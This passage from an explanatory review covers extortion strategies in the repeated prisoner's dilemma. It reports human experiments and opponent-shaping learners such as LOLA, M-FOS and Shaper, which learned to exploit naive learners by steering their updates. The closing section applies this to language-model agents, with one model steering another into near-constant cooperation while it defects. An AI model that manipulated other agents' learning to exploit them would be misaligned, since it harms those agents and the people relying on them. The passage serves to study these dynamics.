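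Win-stay, lose-shift, or (1, 0, 0, 1), repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. With these usual payoffs, greedier extortioners earn more against it. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) shows that it becomes unbending when S + T is less than 2P, which means that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than if both defected. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, an extortioner with χ = 3 still enforces its three-to-one ratio, but both players lose: the extortioner averages −0.52 and win-stay, lose-shift averages −0.17.

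### An extortioner that stays put, or adapts some other way

An unbending strategy benefits the co-player only if the extortioner adapts. Otherwise, the co-player earns less in every round than it would by submitting. At χ = 3, this loss is 0.41 per round for the generous strategy, 0.61 for the Gambler and 0.91 for tit-for-tat. The extortioner would gain 0.50, 1.09 and 2 per round respectively by becoming fair, so the strategies that give it a stronger incentive to adapt also lose the co-player more if it doesn't.

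An adapting opponent also doesn't have to stay within the family of extortion strategies and change only χ. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023), the learner can choose any probability of cooperating after its co-player cooperates and any probability after its co-player defects. The two play a donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses $c$ and the other player gains $b$.

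Against an unbending zero-determinant strategy, such as a generous one, the learner always earns more by returning cooperation more often, so it ends up returning cooperation every time, whatever policy it starts with. Against strategies like the Gambler, reciprocating is still the learner's best policy if $b/c$ is at least 1.62 (the golden ratio), but a learner that starts out too uncooperative may never find it.

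One of their examples shows that a strategy can be unbending to extortioners and still let a plain defector exploit it. With $b=4$ and $c=1$, the unbending player uses (1, 0.75, 0, 0.3125). Suppose the learner never cooperates after a defection. If it returns cooperation less than one time in seven, returning it slightly more often lowers its payoff, so it drifts toward always defecting. It ends up with 2.22 a round, instead of 3 from mutual cooperation. The unbending player still cooperates in 56% of rounds and averages −0.56, below the mutual-defection payoff of 0.

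Chen and Fu also let both players adapt, at different speeds. When the extortioner adapts much faster, the result is close to that for a fixed unbending player, and when the other player adapts much faster, it is close to Press and Dyson's original case. In between, the two can enter an arms race in which a quick gain for one of them gives the other more influence later. Chen and Fu find that even a fast-learning player can bring about fairness if it keeps some of its unbending character. (When two extortioners both learn, each of them is also a target.)

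A player may not recognize extortion, and one that does may soon stop resisting because submitting gives it a higher payoff. Recognition is difficult because an extortioner often looks like a slightly unreliable reciprocator, and the formal definition depends on all four of its cooperation probabilities. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting it. A player can also avoid having to recognize extortion by using an unbending strategy against everyone. It then needs to know only whether its opponents are likely to adapt.

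If a player uses one strategy against everyone, how that strategy treats harmless opponents matters, and the two examples treat them differently. Suppose each strategy defects once by accident against a player who always cooperates. The generous strategy returns to cooperation with probability 1/2 in each following round. The Gambler resists extortion, but it never cooperates after exploiting a cooperator, so it keeps defecting until another accident happens, getting 5 a round while the other player gets 0.

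### Extortion in evolving populations

Evolution also limits extortion, even if nobody tries to resist it. A successful strategy becomes more common in a population, so it meets more copies of itself. Two extortioners hold each other to the mutual-defection payoff, so extortion earns less as it spreads.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated the donation game with players who tend to imitate higher earners and occasionally try a new strategy. When the new strategy could be any memory-one strategy, evolution favored extortion only in very small populations. With the costs and benefits in their simulations, populations of more than ten spent no more time near the extortion strategies than expected by chance. In larger populations, strategies like win-stay, lose-shift took over. Players using these strategies do poorly against an extortioner but cooperate with one another. In direct competition with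 extortioners, win-stay, lose-shift has the higher average payoff once the population exceeds 1 + χ.

Small populations help extortioners because relative payoffs matter more there. In a population of two, a player spreads by outscoring the other, which an extortioner is well placed to do. In Chen and Fu's example, an extortioner with χ = 2 gets 2.0 against the Gambler, which gets 1.5, but two Gamblers get 3 each and two extortioners get 1 each. Selection favors the extortioner in a population of two, but it favors the Gambler in a population of three or more. Chen and Fu also simulated a population of 100 with several strategies and the usual payoffs. Extortioners almost disappeared under strong selection, and the Gambler, tit-for-tat and a generous strategy were all more common than average.

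According to Hilbe and colleagues, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze independently found in 2013 that zero-determinant strategies do not prevail in large populations. Adami and Hintze used the usual payoffs instead of those of the donation game, so the result does not depend on that special case. They also considered players who carry a recognizable tag and extort only those without it, which would spare extortioners the low payoffs they get from one another. Stewart and Plotkin found in 2013 that generous strategies can compete in large populations, where they do about as well as win-stay, lose-shift.

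Extortion can help a population move from defection to cooperation, even though extortion itself doesn't last. A population of players who always defect can stay that way for a long time when the only alternative is win-stay, lose-shift. Extortioners do exactly as well as defectors when the two meet, so they can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then replace the extortioners if the population is large enough. Tit-for-tat can help a population escape defection in a similar way.

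The outcome is very different if extortioners and their targets belong to separate populations, as hosts and their symbionts do. Extortioners then never meet each other, but they still have to resist defecting outright once their partners always cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues find that the slower-evolving population can do this. In one simulation, slowly evolving hosts adopted extortion, their faster-evolving symbionts learned to submit, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. Adapting quickly helps the symbionts at first, but it puts them in the same position as a naive learner facing a fixed extortioner.

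### How people respond

People can refuse an extortioner for reasons other than their score in the game. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 German biology students play 60 rounds each against a computer program. They did not tell the students how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. According to a later analysis of the data, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, the payoffs in euros were one-tenth of the usual prisoner’s dilemma values, so mutual cooperation paid each side €0.30.

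Sixteen students faced a strong extortioner with χ = 3, and fourteen faced a mild one with χ = 1.5. Another sixteen faced a strongly generous program and another fourteen a mildly generous one, with matching slopes. In all four groups, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. If students had done so, the extortionate programs would have earned more than the generous ones.

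Both extortionate programs outscored the students they played, but both earned less than the generous programs. Strong extortion averaged €0.192 a round and mild extortion €0.208, while mild generosity averaged €0.235 and strong generosity €0.237. Against a player who always cooperated, a strong extortioner would average about €0.373 a round in the long run, so the students denied it about half of what it could have earned.

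They did this by cooperating in only 34.2% of rounds with extortioners, compared with 67.7% with generous programs. Between the first and last ten rounds, cooperation with generous programs rose from 53.0% to 76.0%, while cooperation with extortioners rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. A third of the students facing extortioners did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds, compared with only one of the thirty facing generous programs.

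Refusing cost the students money. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating ten percentage points less often lowered a student's earnings by €0.011 a round and the program's by €0.029. The program therefore lost 2.6 times as much as the student, which is close to the theoretical ratio of 3 and to the ratios experimenters typically use when they let people pay to punish each other.

One possible explanation is that 60 rounds were too few for the students to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered comparable incentives, yet people learned to cooperate with them. Students also tended to copy their opponent, cooperating 81.1% of the time after it had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. More than half said afterward that a concern for equality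 had influenced their decisions. A student facing an extortioner had to choose between the highest possible payoff and an equal one, whereas a generous program allowed both.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations by varying the length of the game and what players knew about their opponent. In China, 256 students each played against either the same strong extortioner or the same strong generous program, for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. The experimenters told half the students that they were playing against a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. Each of the eight combinations had 32 students.

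| Length and information | Which program earned more? | Trend in cooperation with the extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds, not told about the program | Generous | No significant trend |
| 60 rounds, told about the program | No significant difference | No significant trend |
| 500 rounds, not told about the program | Generous | Falling |
| 500 rounds, told about the program | Extortionate | Rising |

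The extortionate program scored higher than the generous one only when students played a long game and knew that they faced a program. Under those conditions, the extortioner averaged 2.94 a round and the generous program 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, slightly more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. The students did much worse against the extortioner. The linear relations that the two programs enforce between the players' payoffs imply that students averaged about 1.65 against it and 2.75 against the generous program.

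In the long game without information about the program, cooperation with the extortioner fell, and the generous program's advantage was even clearer than in the short game. More time alone did not make people submit, so it is unlikely that the students in the German experiment simply needed more practice. A difference between the two groups of students is also an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues reproduced the German result under the same conditions.

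They suggest that people demand less fairness and reciprocity from a machine than from another person. The students who knew about the program were indeed more willing to cooperate after it had defected, which a player must do to earn the most against an extortioner. The length of the game would then matter because the program acts at random, so players need many rounds to find out that cooperating earns them more on average.

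The same results also fit a more calculating motive, in which people refuse because it might teach the opponent to behave better. This makes sense against a person, who can learn, but not against a fixed program. The students who weren't told about the program were told that their opponent was "fixed", but they may have taken this to mean that they would play the same person throughout. An experiment could separate the two motives by pairing people with a human opponent who they know is committed to one strategy. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat such an opponent like a computer.

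A human extortioner can also respond to refusal, and then the result depends on both sides' incentives. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other in repeated games but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

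A reward for winning can make an extortioner less likely to yield when its partner resists. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had students play each other for 49 rounds and offered some groups a bonus for outscoring the partner. When there was a bonus, players who resisted extortion could still reduce the extortioner's earnings by defecting occasionally, but they tended to give up and lose. The bonus gives the extortioner a reason to hold out, since agreeing to an equal split would also mean giving up its chance of winning the extra money.

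Unequal power has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski gave one player in each group the power to replace a partner. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners. They cooperated in 37.1% of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59.2%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 cents for powerful players who did not extort. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Refusal carried an extra risk for these partners because the extortioner could look for someone more compliant instead of offering a fairer split.

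## How did reinforcement learners come to discover extortion?

The extortionate programs in the experiments with students followed a formula that theorists had already worked out. A learning agent has to find such a strategy by itself, and a naive learner is unlikely to do so. Extortion raises an agent's score only after the co-player has learned that it scores more by cooperating, and the naive update ignores this learning. Agents therefore learned extortion only once they took their co-players' learning into account. The first method of this kind, from 2017, looks one learning step ahead and mostly produced tit-for-tat. Five years later, a method that looks a hundred steps ahead produced strategies close to Press and Dyson's.

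### Looking one step ahead

Foerster and colleagues called their method Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Where a naive learner uses only the co-player's current parameters, a LOLA agent improves its expected reward against the parameters that the co-player will have after its next update, on the assumption that the co-player is a naive learner:

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

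Here $\Delta\theta^2$ is the predicted change in the co-player's parameters, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the size of the co-player's learning step. If the step is small, agent 1's expected reward changes by roughly the product of $\Delta\theta^2$ and the gradient $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$. Agent 1 can influence that step, because the direction in which agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Differentiating through the step gives the LOLA update:

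$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{T}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from small changes in agent 2's behavior, and the second derivatives measure how agent 1's behavior alters what agent 2 learns. Their product moves agent 1 toward behavior that leads agent 2 to learn behavior that benefits agent 1.

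A small example shows the effect. Papers on learning usually give the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when one player defects against a cooperator. This is the same as starting every round at −2, paying 1 to cooperate, and receiving 2 if the other player cooperates. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after agent 2 has cooperated and $b$ after it has defected, so over a long game it cooperates in a fraction $x=b+(a-b)y$ of the rounds. The average payoffs are

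$$V^1=-2+2y-x,\qquad V^2=-2+2x-y$$

A small increase in $y$ changes agent 2's payoff at the rate $2(a-b)-1$. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate only if $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than 1/2.

If all three probabilities start at 1/2, a naive agent 1 never creates that gap, because cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 each time and its updates reduce both $a$ and $b$. The LOLA term adds $2\delta\eta(2-a+b)$ to $a$ and subtracts the same amount from $b$. In the first update, $a$ changes by $\delta(4\eta-1/2)$ and $b$ by $-\delta(4\eta+1/2)$, so the gap opens. If η is above 1/8, $a$ also rises. Agent 1 is becoming a reciprocator, and once the gap passes 1/2, agent 2 starts learning to cooperate.

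The same two numbers can describe extortion. If $b$ is 0, agent 1's gain over mutual defection is always $(2-a)/(2a-1)$ times agent 2's gain. This ratio is the extortion factor. It is 1 when $a=1$, which is tit-for-tat, and 3 when $a=5/7$, and it grows without limit as $a$ falls toward 1/2. To move from tit-for-tat to extortion, an agent only has to defect sometimes after its co-player cooperates.

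Two LOLA agents mostly ended up at the fair end of this range. With exact derivatives, they averaged −1.06 a round, and Foerster and colleagues put the probability that they played tit-for-tat at 81%. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, the figures were −1.17 and 66%. Meulemans and colleagues later explained why LOLA agents cooperate only when they look a short way ahead. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent took the larger share of the gains over mutual defection. It averaged −1.28, a gain of 0.72, while the learner averaged −1.54, a gain of 0.46.

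Foerster and colleagues also tested whether a more sophisticated agent could exploit LOLA. Their "second-order" agent assumes that its co-player uses LOLA and differentiates through the LOLA update. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that a LOLA agent earned in the same position. Foerster and colleagues still expected that LOLA learners could be exploited unless LOLA was itself an equilibrium, and they proposed looking for exploits with global search instead of gradients.

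### Two LOLA agents in a game of Chicken

LOLA's good results in the prisoner's dilemma depended partly on the game. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) also tested LOLA in Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 100.

Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged 0.94 a round and the learner averaged −0.97. A LOLA agent goes straight with high probability after a single update against most random policies, and the naive learner learns to swerve. When two LOLA agents met, both went straight, and each averaged −85.96. The two payoffs sum to zero in every round without a crash, so the agents crashed about 86% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two extortioners hold each other to the mutual-defection payoff, which is mild by comparison.

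In this case, each LOLA agent wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner that will give way. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call the resulting behavior "arrogant" in *COLA*. Earlier researchers had suspected that the same assumption also explained why, in some simple games, LOLA moves away from stable solutions that naive learners would find. In one such game, the Tandem game, this leaves both agents worse off.

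An obvious fix is higher-order LOLA, in which each agent assumes the other uses LOLA, then that the other assumes this as well, and so on. Willi and colleagues found that this works only if the agents look ahead by small steps. In the Tandem game, they measured how far each agent's assumption about the other was from the truth. With a step size of 0.1, this error fell from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 for sixth-order LOLA, but with a step size of 1, it rose from 128 to 131,072.

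Willi and colleagues' method, Consistent LOLA, avoids the endless regress by training neural networks to produce a pair of updates in which each agent predicts the other correctly. This brought the error close to zero at every step size they tried in the Tandem game. But they also proved that agents with correct predictions can still miss the stable solutions, so the false assumption cannot be the whole explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agents earned nearly the highest possible total payoff without learning tit-for-tat, but that payoff doesn't show whether they would retaliate against an exploiter.

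### Learning over a hundred updates

LOLA has two other limitations. It looks only a short way ahead, and it needs the co-player's parameters, or at least an estimate of them, to calculate how the co-player will learn. Lu and colleagues removed both with Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, which treats the co-player's entire learning process as a game. Each move in this larger game is an episode, a complete run of the original repeated game. Training goes as follows:

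1. M-FOS and a new co-player start with random policies.
2. They play an episode. In the simple matrix games, the program calculates the expected payoffs exactly instead of sampling moves.
3. The co-player updates its policy with its own learning rule. A neural network called the meta-policy chooses the policy that M-FOS will play in the next episode.
4. After 100 of these updates, an optimizer adjusts the meta-policy to increase M-FOS's total reward over all the episodes. Then the process starts again with another new co-player.

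M-FOS can discover by trial and error how its policies affect the co-player's behavior, so it does not need a formula for how the co-player learns. A loss in the fifth episode is worthwhile if it raises rewards by more in the fiftieth. LOLA, by contrast, gives no weight to anything beyond the next update.

Although M-FOS is model-free, its meta-policy in the matrix games receives the co-player's cooperation probabilities from the previous episode, and only the co-player's learning rule is hidden. M-FOS also trains against a very large number of fresh learners before its evaluation. Someone who wanted to manipulate a real system this way would need either a good simulation of it or many opportunities to experiment on it.

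### Exploited updates in one match, extortion in another

Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round, and the learner averaged −2.14. The learner would have been better off defecting in every round, which guarantees at least −2. With these payoffs, the players' average scores depend only on how often each of them cooperates, so the scores imply that the learner cooperated about 95% of the time and M-FOS about 40%.

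Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner's policy shifted in response, but its gradient steps were too small for it to reach the best reply before M-FOS switched again.

M-FOS was profiting from slow updates, not extorting the learner. A victim of extortion scores higher than it would under mutual defection, but this learner scored 0.14 a round lower. M-FOS's own score is not enough to identify extortion, because an extremely greedy extortioner could earn almost −0.5 from a fully cooperative co-player.

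To remove that source of profit, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy and takes 1,000 gradient steps toward the best reply before playing. This resembles the leader-follower setup in which Press and Dyson's strategies do well. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, well above the −1 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs fell close to a straight line that favored M-FOS, as they would against a zero-determinant extortioner.

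This score matches the example with $a=5/7$, in which the extortioner cooperates five times in seven after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. That extortioner has an extortion factor of 3 and earns −0.71 against a co-player that always cooperates. The co-player gets −1.57, 0.43 more than it would from mutual defection. M-FOS may not have used exactly this policy, but its score implies a similar split of the payoffs. With these payoffs, no co-player could have earned more than −1.58 while M-FOS averaged −0.71.

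The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a post about this research, describes the learned strategy in similar terms. The strategy responds to defection with defection, but to cooperation with cooperation only most of the time. M-FOS could in principle have extorted a higher payoff, up to nearly −0.5, but the co-player would then have gained very little by cooperating and might not have learned to do so within 1,000 gradient steps.

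| Co-player in the prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS | Co-player | Co-player compared with mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | 0.14 worse |
| Learner that replies to the announced policy | −0.71 | At most −1.58 | Up to 0.42 better |

Faster learning would have protected the naive learner from the loss in the top row, but the co-player in the bottom row already learns almost as fast as possible. It gets extorted because it takes M-FOS's policy as given and looks for the best reply. To get a fairer split, it would have to refuse unfair terms even when that lowers its own reward, as many of the students did. The Cooperative AI Foundation post notes that the artificial agents M-FOS trained against did not do this, with the possible exception of other M-FOS agents.

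Lu and colleagues believe that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover zero-determinant extortion. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised researchers, includes this result and LOLA's rediscovery of tit-for-tat. It points out that M-FOS came only a decade after Press and Dyson's paper, so with slightly different timing a machine might have found extortion first. That is plausible, but the training setup helps explain the discovery. If a co-player gives the best reply to any announced policy, an agent that maximizes its own reward should announce an extortionate one. Simulated evolution had already produced extortion in Hilbe and colleagues' model of hosts and symbionts.

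### Two optimizers with different results

Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy in two ways and reported the better result for each opponent. One optimizer was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. The other was a genetic algorithm, which makes many randomly altered copies of the best network so far, tests them, and keeps the winner. The main results therefore combine two different versions of M-FOS, which an appendix reports separately. Each cell below gives M-FOS's average payoff first and the co-player's second:

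| Co-player | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

M-FOS pushed the naive learner below the mutual-defection payoff of −2 only when it was trained with PPO. With the genetic algorithm, the learner averaged 0.31 above that payoff and M-FOS averaged 1.25 above it, a ratio of about four to one. Those averages are consistent with extortion, although M-FOS may have changed its policy along the way. Whether M-FOS drives naive learners below −2 therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on the learners' slow updates.

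The pattern reverses against LOLA. M-FOS trained with PPO gained no advantage, while the genetic algorithm left the LOLA agent worse off than if it had always defected. This fits what Foerster and colleagues expected in 2017. Their gradient-based attack on LOLA failed, and so did PPO, which also follows gradients, but the genetic algorithm's broader search succeeded. An agent can therefore look safe only because the attacker's search was too weak.

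M-MAML, the other opponent in the table, is a baseline that Lu and colleagues built. It learns a good starting policy and then updates it like a naive learner. The starting policy it found was close to tit-for-tat, and it did well against every opponent except M-FOS. A player who sticks to tit-for-tat can hardly fall behind its co-player, but M-MAML keeps learning, so M-FOS could lead it away from its starting policy and weaken that protection.

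Which agent commits first can also matter. In Chicken, M-FOS lost to LOLA −0.94 to 0.87 when it had to start with a random policy, because LOLA was already going straight after its first update. When M-FOS could choose its starting policy, it won 0.5 to −1.5, because it could start influencing LOLA before LOLA committed to going straight.

### M-FOS against copies of itself

When two M-FOS agents train together, each can learn by trial and error against the other, so neither needs to model the other's reasoning. But training them side by side is unreliable because the outcome depends heavily on where they start, much as it does with naive learners.

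Lu and colleagues guided the M-FOS agents by gradually changing their training opponents. At first, every agent trained against naive learners. The probability of meeting a naive learner, λ, then fell from 1 to 0 as other M-FOS agents took the learners' place. It fell slowly enough for the agents to keep playing nearly optimally against the current mix of opponents. At the end of training, the agents averaged −1.01 against each other and mostly played tit-for-tat.

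M-FOS thus cooperates with an equal and exploits a weaker learner. The co-player is protected by its own ability to retaliate, not by any restraint from M-FOS. The Cooperative AI Foundation post argues more optimistically that a world full of M-FOS agents would be "maximally pro-social". That conclusion assumes that everyone uses M-FOS and the agents train together on a suitable schedule. The result also depends on how the agents are built, since Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS failed with sequence models.

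The post reports one way to make M-FOS treat weaker learners well. When Lu and colleagues rewarded it for the average payoff of both players, it led every co-player they tested to full mutual cooperation. It had the same ability to influence another agent's learning as before, and the new objective changed how it used that ability. However, this solution requires the developer to choose that objective, and an agent rewarded only for its own payoff has no incentive to avoid extortion.

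### What memory adds

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), published around the same time as M-FOS, presents a simpler version of the same idea. Its agent plays one fixed policy while a naive learner goes through 50 updates. An outer loop then adjusts the policy to increase the agent's total reward over the learner's whole training, and repeats this 10,000 times. The policy consists of five cooperation probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

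Balaguer and colleagues tested this agent in all 12 basic types of symmetric game with two players and two moves each. They compared it with several well-known strategies, including tit-for-tat, always defecting, win-stay-lose-shift, and an agent trained with LOLA. It matched the best of them in 11 of the games and clearly beat them in the prisoner's dilemma. This exception is consistent with Press and Dyson's work, since a fixed extortionate policy can earn more than tit-for-tat in that game.

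They also used the method for a benevolent purpose. Four participants decided how much of their money to put into a common pool, which grew by 60%, and the agent decided how to divide the proceeds. Its reward was the participants' average welfare. The policy it learned outperformed several standard ways of dividing the pool, both with simulated learners and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. (Many participants dropped out, and the analysis excluded the 39% of responses that random moves had replaced.)

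The Good Shepherd agent cannot change its policy while the learner is learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) studies what the agent loses as a result. The paper distinguishes two kinds of memory. "History" is what has happened so far in the current episode, which an agent needs in order to reward or punish recent moves. "Context" is what happened in earlier episodes, which lets an agent follow how the co-player's policy is changing.

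M-FOS uses two separate networks to handle history and context. Khan and colleagues replaced them with a single recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and called the resulting agent Shaper. Shaper keeps this state when an episode ends and the learner updates, and clears it only when it faces a new learner. They optimized Shaper with evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered versions of a network and moves toward those that get more reward.

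In a prisoner's dilemma with a finite number of rounds, they compared the three methods against naive learners trained with PPO. The payoffs are theirs, and the approximate cooperation rates follow from the payoffs:

| Trained agent | Agent's payoff | Learner's payoff | Agent cooperates | Learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | 100% |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 27% | 83% |
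| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 | 80% | 90% |
| Another naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0% | 0% |

Khan and colleagues call all three trained agents' policies "extortion-like", but only the Good Shepherd left its learner better off than under mutual defection. The learner gained 0.7 and the Good Shepherd gained 1.0. Because the Good Shepherd's policy stays fixed, a learner has time to find a good reply. Shaper and M-FOS instead exploited the learner's update process. The learner facing Shaper cooperated nearly all the time while Shaper nearly always defected, and it lost 0.8 a round compared with always defecting.

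Extortion is impossible in matching pennies, so the game isolates the effect of memory. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, and either can secure an average of 0 by choosing at random, so a player can average more than 0 only through the other's mistakes. Against a naive learner, The Good Shepherd averaged 0.0, M-FOS 0.8 and Shaper 0.9. The Good Shepherd plays a fixed policy, so the learner could work out the best reply to it. M-FOS and Shaper have memory, and they kept changing their policies before the learner could do the same against them.

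Khan and colleagues then cleared Shaper's memory after every episode of matching pennies. Its payoff fell from 0.5 to 0 when episodes lasted two rounds, but stayed at 0.5 when they lasted 100. A long episode gives Shaper enough time to work out the learner's current policy from scratch.

In another test, the learner in the prisoner's dilemma stopped updating after two episodes, without any signal to Shaper. Shaper detected the change and adjusted, defecting if the learner's policy was now fixed on defection and exploiting it if the policy was to cooperate. Shaper averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory of earlier episodes. An agent that stops learning can no longer be manipulated through its updates, but it may remain easy to exploit if it stops while its policy is to cooperate.

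### The Coin Game and its problems

Cooperation is a single move in a matrix game, but in more realistic settings it takes a series of actions whose purpose may not be clear until later. Researchers have usually studied this kind of cooperation with the Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. Two players, one red and one blue, move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. If both take every coin they can reach, each scores 0 on average.

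LOLA agents learned to cooperate at least partly in this game. About 80% of the coins they picked up were their own color when each agent had access to the other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from behavior. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of color.

M-FOS produced a much less equal result against a naive learner trained with PPO. M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner −24.62. Two such learners playing each other scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. Here M-FOS saw only a record of past play, not the learner's parameters. Lu and colleagues found that the learner increasingly picked up coins of its own color, which suggests that M-FOS had taught the learner to cooperate without cooperating equally in return.

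Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with more methods. Their scores are per episode and not on the same scale as those of Lu and colleagues:

| Trained agent | Agent's score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Two naive learners trained together | 0.47 | 0.26 |

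Shaper appeared to test its co-player before deciding how to treat it. It took a coin of its own color about 15% of the time when nobody had yet picked up a coin, and about 25% of the time when the co-player had already cooperated. Later in training, it still returned cooperation about a quarter of the time. Khan and colleagues think it did so because a co-player whose cooperation was never returned would probably learn to defect.

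The Good Shepherd's high score was harder to explain, because it has almost no memory and shouldn't be able to punish earlier defections. Khan and colleagues found that an agent can often infer those defections from the current board. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, they almost certainly both just went for the same coin. An agent can therefore retaliate without memory, so success in the Coin Game doesn't show that it can handle cooperation that unfolds over time.

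They also found that the agent, which is an expert at moving around the grid by the end of training, could collect the coins before a new learner reached any. This left the learner with almost nothing to learn from, so it could do badly because it never learned to play, even if nobody had shaped its behavior. Khan and colleagues largely fixed this by showing each player the grid with itself at the center, which helped beginners learn to collect about as many coins as their opponents. Lu and colleagues had used the original version, so part of M-FOS's lead there may have come from greater skill.

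The Coin Game also has no safe fallback like always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. A slower player loses 2 points every time a faster one takes a coin of its color, and no policy can fully prevent this. A very low score could therefore mean that the learner made mistakes or that it was just too slow. In Shaper's case, the learner's score fell further with more time, reaching −4.84 after 5,000 episodes.

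### A harder game with a more equal outcome

Khan and colleagues also tried a more demanding grid game called IPD in the Matrix. Players see only part of the grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits another with a beam, they play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each player's coins determine how likely it is to cooperate. For example, a player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates with probability 25%.

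Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode. Shaper earned 22.44 against a naive learner, which earned 21.49. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd each earned about 16, less than the learners they shaped, which earned about 24. After 1,000 episodes, Shaper's learner had also moved slightly ahead of Shaper.

Shaper got this result by controlling what the learner could do. In the first 20 episodes, it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, and left mainly cooperate coins for the learner. The learner was then rewarded while holding cooperate coins, and it kept collecting them later. Shaper also benefited when the learner improved, since neither player can earn anything until both have picked up a coin. An agent that maximizes its own reward can therefore end up with a nearly equal split if the game makes a capable partner valuable enough. The split depends on the game, though,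 since the same method left its learner with −2.8 a round in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Agents that had trained only against naive learners did not always earn much when they played each other. Two Shapers earned about 16 each in this game, as did two M-FOS agents. But a Shaper and an M-FOS agent earned only 7.3 and 5.1, and two Good Shepherds earned nothing. None of these agents had gone through a schedule like the one Lu and colleagues used to introduce M-FOS agents to each other gradually. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) later applied the same training scheme to language models, with one model adjusting its parameters only after it has watched a naive learner go through several updates.

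## Can language-model agents be exploited while they learn?

M-FOS and Shaper were small networks that started from random behavior and faced learners that did the same. A language model instead starts with habits from its earlier training and reads the rules of a game as text. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi, tested whether one language model could still steer what another learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the steering model ended up defecting in almost every round while the learner cooperated in almost every round.

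### How ShapeLLM works

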